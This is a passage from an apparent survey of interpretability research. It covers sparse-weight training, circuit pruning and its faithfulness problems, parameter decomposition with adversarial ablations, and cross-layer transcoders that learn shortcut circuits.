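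Self-repair can also hide damage from compression. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the model's output fell by only 0.54. In the 12-billion-parameter model, with better settings, 91% of the loss reached the output. In all these experiments, the researchers left the suppression heads undamaged. Ordinary compression doesn't deliberately spare them, so less repair may occur in practice.

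## Small circuits in models trained with sparse weights

Pruning vision transformers after training did not give them smaller circuits, but training with sparse weights from the start might. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way on Python code and found circuits small enough to draw in full. A later replication also produced small circuits, but several of them did not describe how the unpruned model works.

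### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues train an ordinary transformer but add one operation to each training step. After updating the weights, they keep the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. That fraction falls from 100% to its target over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

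A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still computes an update for it and the next pruning step keeps it if the update makes it large enough. The researchers also leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons stop working.

Although the weights in these models are sparse, about a quarter of the activations at each point can be nonzero, and one dense table stores how likely each token is to follow any given token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs of tokens, and the table is easy to interpret.

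### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right continuation depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

The researchers then search for the smallest circuit that performs each task. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

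Each node gets a mask that is either on or off. Switching a node off freezes its activation at the average over the training data. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers use a smooth curve in its place when computing gradients. They adjust the masks to minimize

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\times(\text{number of nodes switched on}),$$

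where *λ* sets how strongly to favour small circuits. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86$ for the correct token.

The researchers compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted their training data about equally well. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task, so the rest of the network could not do the task alone.

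However, counting edges favours sparse models. A dense model has 50 edges between ten channels and five neurons, while a sparse model may have only a few. A sparse circuit with 16 times fewer edges could therefore have as many nodes as the dense one.

The researchers also tuned the pruning settings over 256 runs for each combination of model and task. Learned masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores. But a search that tries many combinations of nodes is more likely to find one that gets the right answers by a different method from the full model's.

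### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and depends on one attention head. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector, positive for both single and double quotes. The other is a quote classifier, positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. A positive value makes a double closing quote more likely, and a negative value a single one.

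Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Gao and colleagues found that, on general training text, fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the head's output to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant query therefore preserves about four-fifths of the head's benefit on that text.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the others may matter for different code. The researchers think someone could find this circuit without starting from the quotation task, because there are so few edges to inspect.

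The researchers are less hopeful about harder tasks. The circuit that tracks a variable's type has seven attention channels with 100 edges in total. The circuit that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 edges, and its short description leaves out another 59 components with 1,217 edges. The researchers spent about a day on each of these three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

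The bracket circuit led to correct predictions about the full model. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. For example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. If the model works this way, it should misclassify long nested lists as flat.

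Gao and colleagues confirmed that lengthening the list caused errors in the unpruned sparse model, and it also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. These results are better evidence for their account of the circuit than a low task loss after pruning, because an incorrect account would have been unlikely to predict such specific errors.

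### The cost of sparsity and the bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability, largely because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the dense-block hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help but that sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense ones.

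Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more data improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

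Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before each attention block and each MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention). During training they ran hybrids, in which one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest, and penalized differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

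The researchers tested the bridges by changing the quote classifier in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translating the change through them into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that helps decide whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also had the intended effect on the dense model, but a weaker one.

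These tests show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output, but the dense model may not use the same circuit. The bridges were trained to make activations interchangeable, and the two models could still process those activations differently. The tests also covered only two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model.

### A replication finds circuits the model does not use

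In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a replication on models trained on short stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks doesn't come merely from the dense model's nodes having more connections.

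He then looked for signs that the circuits did not reflect the original model. In one test, he replaced the pronoun task with a meaningless one, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a typical probability above 95%. There is no reason to expect the original model to continue the sentences this way, so the pruning procedure must have assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do something else.

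This is less surprising given the number of possible circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ subsets of 30 nodes, and the search only needs to find one that works. Drori also points to earlier studies in which masking made vision networks with random weights perform well. Circuit size is still somewhat informative, since the real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes. But finding a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the model uses it.

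Another circuit omits an essential step. In the original model, a head attends strongly from the final token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value channels are active almost only on names, so the other tokens contribute little to the average. A reader of this circuit would not learn that the original model finds the name by attending to it. Freezing the keys at their average, as Gao and colleagues do, could produce the same omission, because identical keys would also give every token the same weight.

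Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. In the pruned model, one node had a positive activation at the end of the sentence when the first name was female, and it made "him" less likely. Before pruning, its activation there did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

Drori's third example is less clear. The node is positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names after pruning. If it is near zero on names of the other gender, its value is higher on male names than on female names in both models. Pruning may then have shifted the node's values without changing what it distinguishes.

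### When the training prompts cannot tell two rules apart

The most direct test of whether the circuits generalize used the two-name task. The correct pronoun refers to the first name, and the prompts for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. Two rules give the right answer on all such prompts, but they disagree when the names have the same gender:

| Start of the sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
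|---|---|---|
| "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" | her | her |
| "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged" | her | him |

The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they matched, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, as the wrong rule would.

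The original model may have contained a weak version of the wrong rule, which could help explain why the model did slightly worse on names of the same gender. If so, pruning sometimes kept a minor mechanism and discarded the main one. This is possible because either rule alone is enough on the pruning prompts, just as either factor alone is enough in an OR.

Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would fix this problem. But researchers would have to think of the alternative rule first, and for a less familiar task they may not know which prompts to add.

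### How normalization can help a pruned circuit

Layer normalization can make a small circuit look more capable than it is. It rescales activations to a standard overall size, so when pruning removes most of a model's activity, normalization amplifies what is left.

Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct answer, for a total of 10. Other nodes write an unrelated signal of size 50 in a perpendicular direction. If normalization divides by the total length, the useful signal becomes

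$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+50^2}}\approx 0.20.$$

Now suppose a pruned circuit keeps only five of the useful nodes, with a total of 0.5, and reduces the unrelated signal to 1. The result is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}}\approx 0.45.$$

The circuit keeps 5% of the useful signal but favours the correct answer more than twice as strongly. Dividing by the original length instead would give only 0.01.

Drori tested this by saving the normalization factors from the original model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to names of the same gender in the wider of two models, but worse in the narrower one. Because he tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, either result could partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings.

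After pruning, Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the model's final outputs, which can restore a weakened signal. They write that they aren't sure this step is principled in general.

### Is the pruning at fault, or the training?

Drori concludes that the pruning procedure is flawed but says his results are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising. A sparse model could have simple internal mechanisms even if this procedure often fails to find them.

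The distinction is harder to maintain for the 16-fold reduction in circuit size, because the pruning procedure produced that figure. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the procedure to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. The procedure could, for example, remove random or adversarially chosen sets of the discarded nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they train their decomposition. The new comparison could show a larger or smaller advantage for sparse models.

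Drori's results also don't apply equally to every circuit. He set discarded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that replacing them with their average values might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages throughout and checked their three main circuits by hand, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. They did not check the circuits for their other 17 tasks by hand, so Drori's criticism is more likely to apply to those.

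Researchers have no agreed measure of whether a circuit is a good explanation. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and may only have kept activations in their normal range, so he wasn't convinced that a good explanation had to include them.

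### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of individual weights, from July 2026, avoids the pruning problem because it removes only one weight and leaves the rest of the model intact. For each weight, a language model proposes up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. The researchers then restore the weight only where the rule applies and calculate how much of the lost performance returns:

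$$r=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss after restoring it only where the rule applies, and $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the normal loss. A rule is good if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect and restoring it only elsewhere recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules that restore the weight almost everywhere.

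Restoring one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues only at the words "import" and "from" recovers essentially all of that weight's effect. Another weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Rules that could refer only to the current token failed for this weight, scoring −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rules that could also refer to the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before.

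The share of weights with a good explanation depends on how strict the test is. A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports good explanations for 17–35% of weights in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. The later version's strictest test, which also requires the score to stay consistent across different samples of text, gives lower figures for both but a larger ratio of sparse to dense. Much of the apparent success in dense models came from chance. When the researchers changed the text, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between sparse weights persisted, compared with 47% in the dense model Pythia-70M.

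The share of weights that passed also changed by as much as 30 percentage points when a stronger language model wrote the rules, but it was always higher for sparse models.

A neuron's weights can reveal details that its label leaves out. One neuron that seems to detect digits has nine input weights, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also has weights that suppress it on verbs of thought, such as "believed".

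These explanations describe when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. They also don't show how weights combine, so even a complete list would not amount to a circuit. And since the method removes one weight at a time, it can miss a weight's role when other weights can compensate for its removal. Still, sparse models do better on this test, which is evidence in favor of sparse training that does not depend on finding a circuit first.

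### Adding sparsity to an existing model

Sparse training takes too much compute for large models, so researchers have looked for ways to add sparsity after dense training. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, so that every intermediate unit has a sparse read vector and a sparse write vector. The method alternates between improving each matrix with the other held fixed, and it keeps only a set number of nonzero entries in each.

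The fit minimizes the error in the matrix's outputs on sample text or, without sample text, the error in the weights. At 75% sparsity, fitting to the weights gave a lower relative error in the weights (0.366 compared with 0.415) but preserved the model's predictions less well. The same trade-off affects truncated SVD.

The researchers needed only a few thousand tokens of text to replace one matrix in GPT-2 Small with a close approximation. The comparison methods, which train a replacement for part of the model, needed about a million. At equal prediction error, the sparse factors also needed fewer connections to perform four test tasks. The results were similar for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

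Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder, because the errors accumulated. The researchers compared the result with a model trained using sparse weights from the start:

| Version | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
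| Sparse training from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

Fine-tuning changed the nonzero values but added no connections. The fine-tuned version slightly outperformed the model trained from scratch, using less than 1% as many tokens. On two of the four tasks, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch did little damage or even helped, while removing the circuits from the fine-tuned version clearly hurt performance on all four.

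The comparison has two important limits. The token counts exclude the data used to train GPT-2. The model trained from scratch also kept about 32% of its weights, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, and had no limit on its activations. The results therefore show that sparse factoring can compete with mild sparse training, but they don't test it against the stricter training that produced the 9-edge circuit.

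The units are also much larger than that circuit. GPT-2 has twelve matrices of the type used in the single-matrix test, with 9,208 units in total, or about 767 per matrix. At 50% sparsity, the factors of one such matrix have about 1.18 million nonzero entries. If the single-matrix test used a similar number of units, each unit has roughly 1,500 connections, which is less than half the number in a dense unit but far too many to inspect by hand.

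Yan and colleagues label units by the text that activates them most. Of six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers also warn against treating units that feed into an MLP's nonlinearity as independent, because they found that these units often interact.

Attention can also be made sparse after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that keeps about 0.4% of the attention connections between tokens without raising the original training loss, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method limits which tokens a head attends to, so the weights that compute attention can remain dense.

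### Limiting how many neurons are active

Another option is to leave the weights dense but allow only a few neurons to be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect its output at each token. In an automatic labelling test, the model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing.

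For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer met the same standard, with a median of 12 neurons.

These circuits are small partly because so few neurons are active, at most 40 per token across the five layers. Each circuit also explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task. Removing the 11 neurons still left "eat" with 20% of its original probability, so other neurons can support the same answer.

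The model is also useful for testing other methods, because its units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one MLP's output and compared its features with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and its closest SAE feature was 0.465, well below the usual cutoff of 0.7. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. A method that reconstructs activations can therefore be poor at recovering the units that produced them.

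### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Dense models may not need sparse replacements for every task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared ordinary neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They replaced everything outside a candidate circuit with its average and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained:

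$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here *m* is the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect verbs, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate units replaced. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. SAE circuits were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

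Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used MLP outputs instead of the neurons inside the MLPs. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors the coordinates of the output, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger.

The rest of the improvement came from a better estimate of each neuron's effect. The method treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when computing gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. It ranks neurons by estimated effect rather than searching for a combination that lowers the task loss, so it has fewer opportunities than learned masks to produce a false circuit. It still relies on averages to test the result, so the evidence has some of the same weaknesses.

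Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful labels, which formed groups for concepts such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

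These results are consistent with the evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron can play a clear role in one task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere. The agreement test replaces only MLP neurons and leaves attention running normally, whereas the masks of Gao and colleagues also cover attention. The neuron circuits have few nodes but many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

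## Testing whether a small core is faithful

The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement and the circuits that Drori found for pronouns performed their tasks with the other candidate units switched off. Yet several of Drori's circuits implemented a rule that the original model doesn't mainly use. A single performance score can't show this difference, because "faithful" covers several properties and a core can have some without the others.

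### Six standards for a core

In the earlier case, either of two parts, A or B, is enough. Suppose both are active on every test input where the answer should be yes, and a researcher offers A alone as the core.

| Standard | Requirement | Does A alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The core reproduces the behaviour with everything else off | Yes |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails with only the core off | No, because B still produces it |
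| Completeness | Nothing outside the core contributes | No, because B does |
| Minimality | Removing any part of the core breaks it | Yes |
| Same internal roles | Each part does what it does in the full model | Yes |
| Same behaviour on new inputs | The core and the full model agree beyond the test inputs | No, if some new inputs activate only B |

The four main scGPT factors have nearly the opposite problem. Removing any one of them hurts, but the four alone are not enough.

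*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to test the first two standards. Researchers test sufficiency by restoring a part's normal activation in a run on corrupted input, and necessity by putting the part's corrupted activation into a normal run.

Choosing the smallest core can mean choosing the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a version of the example in which A and B both copy a single input bit. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output. Preferring small circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only complete one, and leaves the other two tied. Intervening on one part at a time distinguishes {A, B} from the smaller circuits. If a researcher forces A to 0 when the input is 1, the model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way.

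### How opposing parts can produce a perfect score

The most common summary of sufficiency is the ratio that Arora and colleagues used:

$$F(C)=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

Here *L* is a loss or a score, *C* is the core, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all candidate parts removed. If the loss is 6.0 with those parts removed, 2.0 in the full model and 2.4 with only the core, the ratio is (2.4 − 6.0)/(2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9. The core recovers 90% of the improvement that the candidate parts provide.

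Omitted parts can affect the output even when the ratio is 1, because their effects can cancel. Suppose *L* is the model's preference for the correct answer. The core contributes 3 points, and two omitted parts, P and S, contribute +2 and −2. The full model scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the core alone also scores 3, so the ratio is 1. On a new prompt where S is inactive, the model scores 5 while the core still scores 3. On the original prompt, adding only P to the core would raise the ratio to 5/3, or about 1.67. Real models contain parts like S, such as the copy-suppression heads that Gupta and colleagues studied.

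Errors can also cancel across prompts. If the model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the core scores 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3. Computing the error separately for each prompt exposes this cancellation, but not cancellation between P and S. Detecting that requires removing P and S separately.

The ratio also depends on what "keeping the core" means, because a circuit may include only one of a component's many outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared tests that keep only the selected connections with tests that keep every outgoing connection of any component where a selected connection starts. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second kind of test. When a circuit looks sufficient in such a test, much of its score may therefore come from connections outside the circuit.

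### Zero, mean or resampled values

A core's score depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Consider one part that always has the value 10, and another that has the value 5 on half of all inputs and −5 on the other half:

| Replacement | Part that is always 10 | Part that is 5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes a constant that the model may rely on | Removes the information |
| Mean | Changes nothing | Removes the information |
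| Value from another input | Changes nothing | Reverses the signal half the time |

Zero ablation can therefore make a core look insufficient merely because a constant is missing. It can also make a group of neurons look more informative than it is, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B.

The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the correct option. Setting them to zero cut that preference by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the preference by 24%. But replacing their values with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, changed almost nothing. The neurons' activations typically had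 a size of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions.

These neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about particular capitals. Comparing them with the random neurons could not show this, because the test must keep the same neurons and use their values from different questions.

Mean and resampled values have drawbacks too. The average of 5 and −5 is 0, a value the second part never takes. An average over the task's own prompts also preserves whatever those prompts have in common, so a core can pass without the parts that detect the task. Resampling inserts only values that occur in practice, but they carry information from another input and can push the model towards a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reviews earlier work on these choices, which concluded that faithfulness scores depend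 on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

### Removing random combinations of unused parts

Most sufficiency tests switch off everything outside the core at once, which is only one of many possible combinations. Parameter decomposition uses a stricter test, requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unused parts we remove. In the example with P and S, removing both leaves the score at 3, but removing only S raises it to 5, so both parts must count as important.

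Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one components, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. A small trained function, the selector, gives each component *c* an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. The method, called SPD, then multiplies the component by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays fully on. A component with importance 0 can end up at any strength from fully off to fully on.

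Training combines three aims:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sum}}=\frac1N\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(W^l_{ij}-\sum_c U^l_{ic}V^l_{cj}\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{random}}=\mathbb E_r\,D\big(f(x\mid W'(r)),\,f(x\mid W)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{few}}=\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p$$

The first loss, in which *N* is the number of weights, makes the components in each layer *l* add up to the original weights. The second uses a measure of difference *D* to compare the original output $f(x\mid W)$ with the output after random removals. SPD also applies this loss to one layer at a time. The third penalizes importance, because otherwise the selector could keep the second loss low by marking every component as important.

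SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then applied it to a two-layer transformer that finds an earlier copy of a marker and repeats the token that followed it. The method recovered the expected two-step circuit, with a single component in five of the six matrices they analysed. The sixth had 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

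The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but its first-layer attention did not. The average divergence between the two models' attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. First-layer attention matters at only one position in this task, so the mismatch may be mostly at positions that don't affect the answer. A decomposed model can pass the output test without preserving the original's behaviour at those positions.

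Narrow data weakens the test further. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences about athletes, only 96 components were active. They warn that training can add new computation to components the model doesn't use on those sentences, which may produce a smaller circuit than the model's own. To discourage this, they replaced random subsets of the layers during training.

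### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Random removals seldom include the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training without an adversary, an optimizer could choose removals that made the outputs worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, VPD, adds a loss for the worst removals that such an optimizer can find:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_r D\big(f(x\mid W),\,f(x\mid W'(r))\big)$$

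The optimizer can alter only components to the extent that the selector marks them as unimportant. The full objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{few}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\text{sum}}.$$

The frequency loss penalizes components that are important too often. The components never add up exactly to the weights, so VPD puts the remainder of each matrix into an extra component, which it always treats as unimportant.

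Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. With the unimportant components at random strengths, the prediction loss was 2.84, lower than the 2.94 with all of them off. The adversary did far more damage, and the damage grew with the number of steps it had for improving its choice:

| Adversary's steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
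| KL divergence from the original predictions | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Uniform guessing over the 50,277-token vocabulary would give a divergence of at most about 10.8, so after 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant components made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. The decomposition does reasonably well on the random test but fails against a strong adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable.

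The short list of components for each input also depends on a selector that, based on its published dimensions, has roughly 540 million parameters, compared with about 28 million in the model outside its token embeddings. The selector can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. The random and adversarial losses make it harder for the selector to supply the answer itself, since its choices don't fix the strength of the unimportant components. But the components alone still don't show which ones matter on a new input.

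### Why the adversary has to be restricted

A test with an unrestricted adversary would reject some decompositions that most researchers would accept. In a model with superposition, unused circuits add small amounts of interference, which mostly cancels. Suppose 10,000 unused components each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 in size. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. This changes the output drastically, even though the model uses none of the removed components for that input.

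To prevent this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch of 128. Interference varies from text to text, so removals tuned to one text should have little effect on other texts, while a systematic flaw in the decomposition should affect many texts. The divergences in the table come from this test, so they are unlikely to be just noise on a single text. Applying the removals found on one batch to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic.

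Training uses an adversary that takes less compute. It starts each batch with its choices from the previous one and improves them in three steps. These choices can differ between texts and positions in the batch, so evaluation needs a fresh adversary.

Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the answer on the removals someone might make in practice. A person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the same components on every input. The decomposition should then predict how that edit affects the model on other subjects, but it need not stay accurate under removals tailored to each sentence.

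### When a transcoder skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that CLTs, whose features can write to several later layers, can get every output right and still misdescribe the computation. Its main example is a network with hand-set weights that computes

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d).$$

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

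$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so one of *e* and *f* equals 1 if *a* and *b* differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if the values within each pair differ.

The trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features read the inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, so the CLT worked as a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, kept both steps of the computation. The CLT's circuit implies that the path from the first layer to the second doesn't matter, but blocking that path breaks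 the real network.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because each active feature adds to the penalty, but writing to more layers adds little once a feature is active. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's write vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1 then adds √9 = 3, while nine separate features would add 9. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage.

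A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, so the toy example doesn't show how often cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) learn this shortcut in language models. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained under matching conditions showed no such imbalance. This difference is consistent with the predicted shortcut, but it doesn't show which intermediate steps are missing.

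Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after a list of verbs in the MIT software licence. The circuit from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) connects early features almost directly to the answer, which suggests pure memorization. The circuit from per-layer transcoders also includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

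The steering result shows these features can influence the answer in the original model, which makes pure memorization less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the per-layer circuit is right. The two transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. The feature sets PIE selects come from CLTs, so they could have the same problem even when they reproduce the answer.

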